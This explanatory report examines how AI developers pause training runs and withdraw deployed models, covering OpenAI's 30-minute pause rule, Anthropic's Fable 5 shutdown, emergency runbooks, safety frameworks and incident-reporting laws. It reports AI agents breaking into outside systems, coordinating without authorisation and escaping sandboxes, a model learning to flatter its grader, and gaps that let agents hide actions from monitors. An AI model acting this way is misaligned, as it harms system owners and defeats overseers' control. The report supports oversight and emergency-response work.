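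The new rule mainly changes who has the burden of proof. On June 27 the run continued because nobody made the case for stopping it, but now a run continues only if somebody makes the case that the alert is false. Clear cases end the same way as before. If staff still aren't sure after looking for half an hour, the run is now paused, where previously it would have continued by default. This probably makes life easier for a junior engineer at three in the morning, who no longer has to defend the lost computing time to a research team.

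The rule is weak because "false positive" can be read in two ways. The June 27 alert was accurate, because there was a port sweep and agents were moving through the network. If a false positive means the behaviour didn't happen, staff would have had to pause. If it can also mean the behaviour happened but was harmless, the same staff could have reached the same conclusion well within 30 minutes and carried on. The severity triggers should prevent this, because unauthorised coordination between agents would require escalation whatever the person on duty thought of it.

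A pause 30 minutes after the July 19 alert would have come at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. But the alert was about accounts behaving oddly on the package server, and responders connected it with ExploitGym only later. At 12:33 they might not have known what to pause, short of pausing everything.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running in July. That is encouraging, but the test is generous because OpenAI improved the monitors during the investigation to better catch the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. Fortune (2026) also noted research showing that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its actual goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to keep models from learning to hide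 their intentions.

None of this helps if there is no alert. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian medical services portal without authorisation on June 18, and the company found out on August 11 while reviewing its models' past activity. A 30-minute clock that starts with the alert would not have helped the company find out sooner.

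### When does a pause pay?

It can make sense to pause on weak evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that pausing loses 1 unit whether or not the alert is real, and prevents a loss of 50 units if it is. If the probability that the alert is real is *p*, letting the run continue loses 50 × *p* units on average. Pausing loses less when 50 × *p* is greater than 1, that is, when *p* is above 1/50, or 2%. To justify continuing, staff would need to be more than 98% sure that nothing is wrong, which is a reasonable reading of "conclusively".

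The threshold rises to 4% if a pause prevents only half of the loss, perhaps because the agents have already copied what they were looking for, or to 10% if the pause costs 5 units instead of 1.

Investigating for half an hour before pausing can be better than pausing at once. Suppose that a tenth of the loss, 5 units, occurs during that half hour, and that staff rule out half of the false alarms and never dismiss a real alert. The expected loss from waiting is then 5*p* for the early damage, plus 1 unit for each alert that still ends in a pause, which is every real alert and half of the false ones. The total is 0.5 + 5.5*p*, which is less than the 1 unit lost by pausing immediately as long as *p* is below about 9%. So a short investigation is worthwhile for doubtful alerts, but for likely ones staff (or the software) should pause the run before anyone investigates. Nobody has published real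 values for these quantities, so a laboratory that used the formula would have to guess them.

A serious objection is that most of these pauses would be for false alarms. Suppose there are 100 alerts, each with a 3% chance of being real. Pausing every time loses 100 units and saves 150 on average, so the rule saves more than it loses, but about 97 of the pauses interrupt somebody's work needlessly. People get tired of this and may start using the 30 minutes to look for an excuse to call the alert false, at which point they have mostly stopped following the rule. And if the chance is really 1%, the 100 pauses save only 50 units on average, which is less than they lose.

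OpenAI held back its largest planned training run after the Hugging Face incident, and said that the whole response came at significant cost and delayed its research. The new monitoring, which is compulsory for the most capable training runs, requires extra computing even when no run is paused. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* puts the increase at roughly 20%.

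Defenders of the rule can reply that it covers only the most severe alerts, which may be rare. Ellis (2026), in *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*, reported that five months of monitoring OpenAI's internal coding agents, over tens of millions of sessions, produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. Many of the moderate alerts came from deliberate tests. Those agents were doing ordinary programming, however, and agents in a hacking test with their safeguards off will surely set off more alerts. A pause also needn't destroy work, since a training run can restart from its last checkpoint. The main loss is the time the company's processors sit idle.

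If severe alerts turn out to be false nearly every time, OpenAI should probably fix the triggers and keep the default. The objection is stronger against extending the rule to moderate alerts, because 1,000 pauses in five months would be a lot. It would help to know what share of severe alerts has been real since August, but OpenAI's August accounts don't include that figure.

### The rule's first public test

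The procedure was about a month old when a case became public. On September 20, an agent in a training run was asked to identify the author of a blog post. It was not permitted to use the live internet, but it reached a public chatbot anyway. According to OpenAI's report, as cited in DonanımHaber's *Durum ciddi*, the agent received an outside answer at 09:50, the monitoring system raised a top-priority alert at 10:02, a human reviewer acknowledged it at 10:05, and the run continued until 12:34.

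The monitoring system raised an alert after 12 minutes, against a goal of 30, and a person looked at it almost immediately, but the response then stalled. OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, said that the run did not stop automatically as expected, and that this caused confusion about whether anyone should have stopped it. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff should have paused the run by about 10:32 and were two hours late.

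| Alert | What staff did | Time from alert to stop |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Advised that the run could continue | No stop; staff took the server offline on July 5 |
| July 19, 12:03 | Began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| September 20, 10:02 | Stopped the run by hand at 12:34 | 2 hours 32 minutes |

The trend is in the right direction, though three cases can't show much, and in July staff first had to find the source of the odd activity. The September delay seems to have come partly from the automation itself. People who expect the software to stop dangerous runs may assume that a run it hasn't stopped isn't dangerous. A runbook could deal with this in one line, such as "if the run has not stopped by itself five minutes after the alert, stop it by hand", but its writer would first have to imagine the automatic stop failing. According to Mediafax, the delay led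 OpenAI to revise its procedures for intervening.

There had been earlier signs in September's case too. OpenAI reviewed its logs and found other occasions when agents had reached outside services by similar means. The monitors had underrated the severity of some of these. According to Mediafax, reviewers sometimes assumed that an agent had not got out because it had failed to get the information it wanted, although its requests had left the sandbox. A detector for this kind of traffic was in place, but according to Clubic's *Après un nouvel incident, OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles*, it was configured to exclude the environment concerned. A strict rule for severe alerts shifts much of the judgement to deciding which alerts are severe, where mistakes can still occur.

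OpenAI then decided not to resume training the model involved, and paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more security testing. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counted this as the company's second halt in three months and reported that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again. A company-wide pause costs far more than a pause of one run, so, as in the example above, it needs a larger potential loss or better evidence to justify it, and it makes sense for people more senior than the person on call to make the decision.

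That pause ended on October 1, when OpenAI resumed frontier training. The company disclosed this on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which also describes how it strengthened its containment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, which counts from September 20, when staff stopped the affected run. The decision to pause everything else came later and became public around September 25, so the wider halt may have been shorter.

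Before restarting, OpenAI set its own agents to attack the research environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the flaws they had used and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It says the exercise revealed no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors, but routes that take some effort may remain. In *What Also Happened*, the blogger thezvi calls OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack highly negligent, but thinks the company has since become much faster to respond and more willing to pause, though it is still slow to disclose incidents.

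Unlike on July 7, OpenAI had stated its conditions for this restart in advance and spent days trying to break its own repairs. It appears to have judged for itself whether it had met those conditions. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), they had not verified the fixes.

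## What does it take to withdraw a deployed model?

To withdraw a model that people already use, a company has to find every place where the model runs, shut it off there and offer customers a replacement, whereas it can stop a training run without any customer noticing. The best-documented withdrawal began on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening and had restored them by July 1.

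### Why there is no single switch

A deployed model is many copies of the same weights, often on servers that belong to several companies. Customers could reach Fable 5 through Anthropic's chat app, programming tool and API, and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's own staff used it too. Other companies had built it into their products, so some people were probably using it without knowing. Outside testers work with versions that Anthropic hasn't released yet, and old checkpoints stay in storage until somebody loads them.

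Removing a model from the app's menu doesn't stop programs from calling it through the API. Blocking new requests may not stop an agent that started a task an hour earlier. Even after staff stop every workload, the weights are still on disk, and a colleague can load them again. Locking the weights prevents this only for the copies the developer knows about, and OpenAI missed a copy in July 2026.

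In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) advise developers to keep records of who can access a model and how, which other companies hold the full model, and where it is hosted. Their advice doesn't cover models with public weights, because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

### Options short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues address cases where a model turns out to be dangerous after release, or becomes dangerous because users find new ways to extend it. They sort the possible responses into five groups, which developers can combine.

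| What the developer restricts | Examples | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Block an account or a group; admit only an approved list | The full model, for everyone still admitted |
| Frequency | Cap the prompts per hour or the number of users | The full model, but less of it |
| Capabilities or features | Filter dangerous answers; shorten the text the model can take in; end fine-tuning (extra training by customers) | Most ordinary use |
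| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications; stop the model from browsing the web | Permitted uses |
| Everything (shutdown) | Remove the model from the market; cut the power; destroy the weights; bar its return until an independent review | Nothing |

They also divide the work into four phases. During **preparation**, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, settles who decides, and agrees on fallbacks with customers. During **monitoring**, it watches how the model behaves and how people use it, and separates real incidents from false alarms. During **execution**, staff alert the authorities, contain the damage, work on the cause, and move the most vulnerable customers to their fallbacks. During **recovery**, the developer tests the repaired model, decides whether it may return, compensates customers, and reviews what happened.

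Preparation is by far the largest of these phases, and must be, because nobody can negotiate a contract clause or build a filter during an emergency.

O'Brien and colleagues adapted this early framework from computer security guidance and illustrated it with invented cases, so there is no evidence on whether it shortens real incidents. They also left open how a company should divide the authority to shut a model down.

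Developers now use much of the toolkit, but some of it is older than the framework, and there is no evidence that they took the rest from it. OpenAI had already blocked users in Italy by 2023. Anthropic limited its Mythos models to approved organisations, and it redirects risky cybersecurity requests from Fable 5 to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Preparation seems less advanced. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the severity of jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). It was also still setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. No frontier developer has published a step-by-step procedure for withdrawing a model.

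### The evening of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners. Amazon's researchers then found prompts that made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told government officials about this on June 11.

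The often-repeated claim that Anthropic had 90 minutes to act comes from unnamed sources on Anthropic's side. One told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). A source familiar with Anthropic gave the same figure in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) and said there had been no earlier warning. But officials said they had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* counts the 90 minutes from the written order, which came later in the day, and this doesn't fit the Axios account.

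Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and mentions no 90-minute deadline. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic posted a notice at 8:50 p.m. that it had suspended access, judging by the copy in *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) on IsDown, a site that collects companies' outage notices. Axios reported that users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

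The shutdown therefore happened up to four hours and 40 minutes after the written order, and as much as nine hours after the reported phone call. These times are a poor measure of how long the technical work took, because Anthropic's leaders spent part of the day arguing with the government. They do contradict accounts of an immediate shutdown, such as that of Ashish Tandon, a technology executive quoted in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, who said that the model "was revoked inside ninety minutes".

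Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. US export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export even if that person lives in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. Anthropic could do this without checking anyone's citizenship because it knew which account belonged to the company.

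Anthropic has not said who gave the final order for the shutdown, whether staff had a runbook, which services they switched off first, or what happened to tasks that were still running. It also hasn't said whether foreign employees lost access before customers did, or whether anyone locked the stored weights. Amazon's cloud business told its customers that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions, according to a copy in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). So at least one partner had to act on a request from Anthropic, but we don't know when Anthropic made it or how long Amazon took to act.

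### Bringing the models back

Mythos 5 returned first, after the government approved access for a set of US organisations on June 26. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the set comprised more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 in its own products and API the next day. Anthropic promised to restore access through its cloud partners as quickly as possible.

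Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. Government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards.

Anthropic maintains that Fable 5 gave Amazon's researchers no unique help, because weaker models, including Opus 4.8, found the same vulnerabilities in the company's own tests. If that is right, the withdrawal did little to stop this particular technique, since customers who moved to Opus 4.8 could still get the same help. But the government had a broader worry, and an official told Axios that other models didn't pose the same threat because they had not reached the level of Mythos. Amazon's example doesn't settle whether a better jailbreak could have given someone access to those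 stronger abilities.

### Harm to people who depend on the model

A shutdown also hurts people who were using the model properly. Nolan reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The harm was probably modest, since the model had been out for only three days and Opus 4.8 was still available. Earlier shutdowns also came soon after release. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days.

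Withdrawing a model would be much worse after a year, when hospitals or power companies had built their software around it. O'Brien and colleagues expect this problem to grow, and warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could lead to deaths. They also worry that customers would leave for less careful competitors, which gives a company a reason to delay a shutdown it should make.

Graded options reduce the harm of withdrawal by removing only the dangerous part of a service. In one of the invented cases, a company discovers that people are using its model to run a destabilisation campaign and steal trade secrets. It cuts the hourly prompt limit for nearly everyone but exempts approved emergency services and energy companies. A company that can do this has less reason to hesitate than one that can only do nothing or shut everything down.

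Restricting access to trusted users is a partial measure that helps when the danger comes from users, but it doesn't always work. In another invented case, the company considers keeping the service open to approved customers but decides against it because attackers could take over their accounts. In a third, restricting access doesn't help because the danger comes from the model, which is hijacking other users' requests, so approved customers keep getting bad answers.

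In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig reminds companies that a fallback model may need its own review before they send work to it. A hospital could hardly finish that review on a Friday night, so it would need to approve the fallback in advance.

Anthropic might have avoided the full shutdown in June by sending every coding request to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said officials had first asked the company to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, so they might have accepted such an offer that morning. This is speculation, as no published account records whether anyone proposed it. Filters and caps were no use once the order excluded people by nationality.

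### What a withdrawal runbook would need

The following list is analysis based on the events of June 2026 and the advice of O'Brien and colleagues. No laboratory has published or tested it.

1. **An inventory of every route to the model.** It should cover apps, API names, partner clouds, internal tools, outside testers, running jobs and stored checkpoints. Software should keep it up to date. Aliases need particular care, because a customer's program may ask for "the latest model" without naming it.
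2. **Authority outside office hours.** In the invented case of the hijacked requests, the security team finishes its analysis at 5 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep, and the team leader shuts the model down alone because the playbook allows it. A cautious version would let the duty team suspend a model for a few hours, after which an executive has to confirm the decision.
3. **Selective controls, built and tested beforehand.** Staff should be able to block an account, an organisation, a country or a feature separately. Sorting users by nationality would require identity checks on everyone, and a developer could reasonably decide that this costs too much in privacy and effort. The runbook should then state plainly that an order based on nationality means a full shutdown.
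4. **Instructions for cloud partners.** These should give a contact who answers at weekends, the exact wording of the request, a time limit and a way for the partner to confirm that it has finished.
5. **A fallback for customers.** It needs enough capacity for everyone who will move to it at once, and staff have to check that it doesn't share the fault. Safety-critical customers should hear first.
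6. **Proof that the model is off.** Staff should send test requests by every route, look for jobs that are still running, and record the time of the last answer.
7. **Conditions for restart.** The runbook should say what has to change, who checks it, and which users get the model back first.

The capacity of the fallback model is easy to overlook. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records 12 minutes of errors starting at 10:03 p.m. Eastern on June 12, just after users had lost Fable 5. Anthropic gave no cause. A rush of displaced users could explain the errors, although Opus 4.8 had similar trouble on June 15 and 16. A developer could check the fallback's capacity in advance by sending it a realistic load.

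Proving that a model has been withdrawn is harder than it sounds, because users can lose sight of it while its servers are still running. On July 17 an apparent fault kept users from selecting Fable 5 for 71 minutes, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026). Somebody checking only the app's menu then could have concluded that Anthropic had withdrawn the model again. Customers have to check their own systems as well. Greenberg Traurig suggests that they look for providers that might still route requests to a suspended model, and record when access ended and what replaced it.

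A team can write down an inventory and a list of phone numbers before an incident. The choice between a filter and a full shutdown depends on the incident itself, so a runbook can specify little more than who decides and how long they have. Rehearsing the steps still helps, because staff who improvise under pressure can make things worse, as engineers at the trading firm Knight Capital did in 2012.

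### Restarting in stages

Anthropic's pauses in the summer of 2026 show how a company can restart work one part at a time. On July 30 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic describes its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31.

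It paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. Before resuming its own, it built a classifier that watches for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It also moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation. For outside evaluations, it asked every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to practices that include checking the network settings before each evaluation and having the model try to escape under close supervision. Partners were also asked to confirm that each task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task tends to look for ways around it.

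For several weeks, Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. By August 31 most of this training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review, and others pending an improved classifier. That August, OpenAI similarly let training and tests of its Astra models run if they met its new security requirements and kept many others paused until they did, giving priority to safety work.

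Restarting in stages keeps one difficult environment from delaying the others and limits how much of the work a mistake in the new safeguards affects. It also requires staff to make many small decisions instead of one large one, and they can get those wrong. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and required each repaired environment to pass a new check before reuse. Even so, the company found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed the automated warnings as false alarms and left flawed environments in use too long. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

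A restart sometimes has to begin from an earlier point. In February, staff noticed that Mythos Preview, an earlier model then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It appeared to have learned to please whoever was grading it. Anthropic discarded three days of training, went back to a checkpoint from before the habit began, and changed the environments so that the model would not relearn the habit.

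## What have developers put in writing about emergencies?

Outsiders cannot tell how closely OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff followed a written plan in the summer of 2026, because neither company has published one. The large developers publish safety frameworks, which cover some of what such a plan would, and a few have answered survey questions about their emergency arrangements. Legislators have also begun to require plans and incident reports. Most of this material consists of promises and descriptions, with little evidence that anyone has tested the procedures.

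### Safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a developer sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what it will do before releasing such a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares a dozen frameworks as they stood in 2025. They usually include capability thresholds, security for the weights, limits on how people can use the model, and conditions for halting a planned release.

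The triggers in a framework are mostly test results. If tests show that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company holds it back until the safeguards are better, and staff may have weeks to decide. In an emergency, something has already happened, such as an agent reaching the internet, and staff may have only minutes. One of the few precise response times made public, OpenAI's 30-minute rule, comes from an incident report, not a framework.

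A framework can still help in an emergency if it specifies who has the authority to stop a model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that some frameworks do not clearly assign authority for decisions. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of seven outside experts grade nine developers, five of which also answered a survey.

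| Developer | Grade for its framework | What the institute wants fixed | Is the framework in operation? (developer's answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | Thresholds are qualitative; the company weakened its promise to pause | Mostly |
| OpenAI | C+ | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group, an internal review body | In progress |
| Google DeepMind | C | It is unclear who can halt a deployment independently of the executives | Fully |
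| Meta | C- | Thresholds are hard to measure; there is no auditing mechanism | Mostly |
| xAI | D | No procedure connects a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment | No survey response |

Google DeepMind's answer and the criticism of it can both be right, because a company can follow its whole framework and still leave staff unsure who may switch a model off at night, if the framework doesn't cover that.

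The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous level of capability. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless both paused work over the summer without waiting for anyone else. Those pauses followed specific incidents and mostly lasted days or weeks. The pledges cover pausing because a model has become too capable, which could last for months and cause a company to lose its lead. A company may be willing to pause briefly but not for that long. Even so, staff who want to stop something expensive are in a stronger position if they can point to a written promise.

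### What companies told the survey

The Future of Life Institute's survey has an item on emergencies, in which companies tick the elements they have in place. The institute published answers from Zhipu AI, xAI and OpenAI in 2025 and repeated the item in 2026, when Zhipu AI was calling itself Z.ai.

| Element | Zhipu AI, 2025 | xAI, 2025 | Z.ai, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this in the past year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
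| Can quickly tighten safeguards or restrict abilities such as web browsing worldwide, and has tested this in the past year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has held at least one full live drill in the past year | No | No | Yes |
| Has a written plan with a trigger, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster | Yes | No | Yes |
| Has 24-hour contacts in government for particular risks, such as biological or cyber | Yes | No | Yes |

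("No" means only that the company did not tick the box.)

OpenAI chose "Other" in both years and wrote its own answer. It described formal response plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations, and said it could quickly roll back a model worldwide. As proof, it cited withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. That is stronger evidence than a ticked box, because the rollback happened and outsiders could watch it. But it took around 24 hours, twice the limit in the survey. OpenAI didn't mention a live drill in either answer, although a spokesperson has since confirmed that its teams rehearse scenarios.

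Anthropic also chose "Other" in 2026 and referred readers to its published policies. The Future of Life Institute shows no answer to this item from Google DeepMind or Meta, which did respond to other parts of the survey.

That leaves Z.ai as the only developer in either year to claim a full live drill. It gave no date, scenario or result. Its answers warrant some caution, because in 2025 it told the institute that it had published a safety framework and was implementing it, and in 2026 it said it had not published one yet. It may have read the question differently the second time. The institute's reviewers credited the company with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" but gave its framework a D-. Both judgments could be right, since a team can practise shutting down a model without writing a public policy about it. The practice is probably more useful than the policy when something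 goes wrong.

The 2026 answers also need care because the institute seems to have laid them out incorrectly. On a question about model releases, OpenAI's column contains an answer about Google's Gemini. The five ticks almost certainly belong to Z.ai, given the reviewers' praise and the answer's position between OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

Outsiders can learn more from real incidents than from the survey. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, nine days before Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers. The withdrawal took about nine hours by the longest count. Anthropic did not replace the models with an earlier version, so this wasn't quite the rollback in the survey, but it shows that the company could cut off a model worldwide in less than 12 hours.

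The survey's definition of a tested rollback also covers models that only staff use, which may be harder to roll back. In July 2026, OpenAI found a forgotten research checkpoint days after staff had reported that the whole model family was shut down. A company that tests its rollback only on the public service could wrongly report that it meets the definition.

The Future of Life Institute complained of "the absence of credible control plans" across the industry in the previous edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in December 2025. Its evidence sheet, *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), lists "No public control plan found" for several companies. One other company said in the survey that it had emergency controls, but disclosed no formal plan. By the summer of 2026, the best grade for what the institute calls existential safety had risen from D to D+.

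These grades combine several things, including long-term strategy and support for outside research, so a D doesn't necessarily mean that a company's emergency plan is poor. Though nobody has checked the survey answers, they are more useful for judging emergency plans.

### Guidelight's search for containment plans

In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for frontier AI, looked for containment plans at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. According to Inc. Russia, Guidelight defines a containment plan as a protocol, written in advance, that staff activate when they detect a model trying to get round human control. The plan should state which of the model's permissions staff revoke, who may keep working with the model and under what conditions, and when staff must shut it down completely.

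According to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), Guidelight gave Meta and Anthropic the lowest marks for whether they had published a containment plan. OpenAI got the highest, 3 out of 5. Guidelight found no formal public plan for future incidents at OpenAI either, but gave the company credit for repeatedly stopping work after security incidents and for describing what had to happen before a restart.

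Guidelight used only public material, so even a zero would mean only that its assessors had found no public evidence of a plan. The companies' replies don't settle whether they have one. A Google spokesperson said the assessment did not reflect all of the company's safety measures but did not answer when asked about an internal containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one. OpenAI said it had, and had used, a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work, limiting its distribution or taking it offline.

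The method also favours companies that have had a public emergency. OpenAI earned much of its mark through its response to the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had caused. A developer whose models had never escaped would have had no such response to describe. The timing may also have hurt Anthropic a little, because it published its account of its summer pauses on August 31, about a week after the press reported the marks. Guidelight's assessment is still useful as a measure of what outsiders can verify, which was very little for most of these companies.

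### Should the plans be public?

The main argument for keeping emergency plans secret is security. An attacker who knows which alerts wake somebody up and which are only logged can try to avoid setting off the first kind. A misbehaving model that had read the plan on the web could try the same thing. But keeping a plan off the public website wouldn't hide it from an agent that can search internal files, which weakens this second reason for secrecy. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored passwords and keys from the company's own cloud systems.

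Companies also have a legal reason to be vague. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, pointed out that a company that breaks very specific public commitments could face lawsuits for misleading advertising. This risk explains some of the vague wording in the frameworks and suggests that the vagueness won't go away by itself.

Steven Adler, now Guidelight's chief scientist, argues that companies should set permissions, limits and the threshold for taking a model offline before an emergency. If they keep their plans secret, however, outsiders can't check whether they have done so. A hospital that builds on a model would also want to know how much warning it will get before a shutdown.

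A company can avoid much of this conflict by publishing some parts of the plan and withholding others. The title of the person who may order a shutdown, the time limit for a decision and the date of the last drill are of little help to an attacker. Detection thresholds and network details are more sensitive, but a company can show them to auditors in confidence. In one encouraging example, METR and Redwood Research found a gap in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot review. Few outsiders would have found it by reading even a detailed published plan.

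### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. Developers must report such incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets the usual reporting deadline at 72 hours.

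SB 53 requires developers to have a plan but not to rehearse it. A developer could comply with a sensible one-page plan that its on-call staff have never opened. Because the law holds companies to what they publish, a company that promises a drill every six months and skips one has broken the law, a risk it could have avoided by promising no drills. This adds to the incentive that Li described. Legislators could remove it by requiring every company to run a minimum number of drills.

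In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The accompanying Code of Practice, which companies may sign voluntarily, sets deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Most of these are shorter than California's usual 15 days, though none is as short as its 24-hour limit for imminent danger. Like California's, these deadlines cover reporting to the authorities, so a company can meet them even if it handles the emergency badly.

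The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, come closer to requiring a test. The people who oversee such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Providers must test that their systems meet the Act's requirements, which include this stop function. However, the EU has postponed these rules. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and August 2, 2028, for those embedded in other products.

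Even then, the stop button will apply only to the product, so an employer could halt its hiring software while the model behind it keeps running for everyone else. The test also concerns the software, so it would show that the button works but not that the right person would be available and willing to press it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress by members of both parties in the summer of 2026, would require large developers to build and maintain technical means of shutting down their models in an emergency. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), a company that used one of these means would have to report to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a company to act, and fine it up to $20 million a day for refusing and up to $2 million a day for other violations.

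The duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism is a useful addition, since engineers can hardly know a switch still works without trying it. If the duty to report each use covered brief precautionary pauses, staff might hesitate to make them, even though pauses should be routine under OpenAI's 30-minute rule. The bill would work better if companies could report minor pauses together, say once a quarter.

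### When is it an emergency, and who should hear?

A reporting law needs a definition of an incident, and developers and governments have not agreed on one. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied the problem for RAND, an American research organisation, in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. They found no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response to such an incident, and no consistent approach to escalation across the companies' frameworks.

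A shared reporting threshold would help most when several organisations see parts of the same event. Hugging Face and OpenAI, for example, at first investigated the July 2026 break-in separately. If both had been required to report to the same office at the same level of severity, somebody there might have noticed sooner that they were investigating the same break-in. A government that receives reports from different developers also needs to know whether they mean the same thing by "severe" and "moderate".

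Thresholds are hard to write because people have to set them before they know what the next incident will look like. OpenAI made unauthorised coordination between agents a trigger for escalation only after it had happened, and a threshold written in 2025 would probably have left it out. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, for example, covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether the Hugging Face break-in, which began in a hacking evaluation, would qualify. A broad rule for early warnings, such as "an agent has entered a system that it had no permission to enter", would be easier to apply at night and would leave the harder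 classification for later.

Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider requiring incident reports. They also warn that containment may fail if a model gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. Reporting deadlines can't help in that case, because they usually start when the company discovers the incident.

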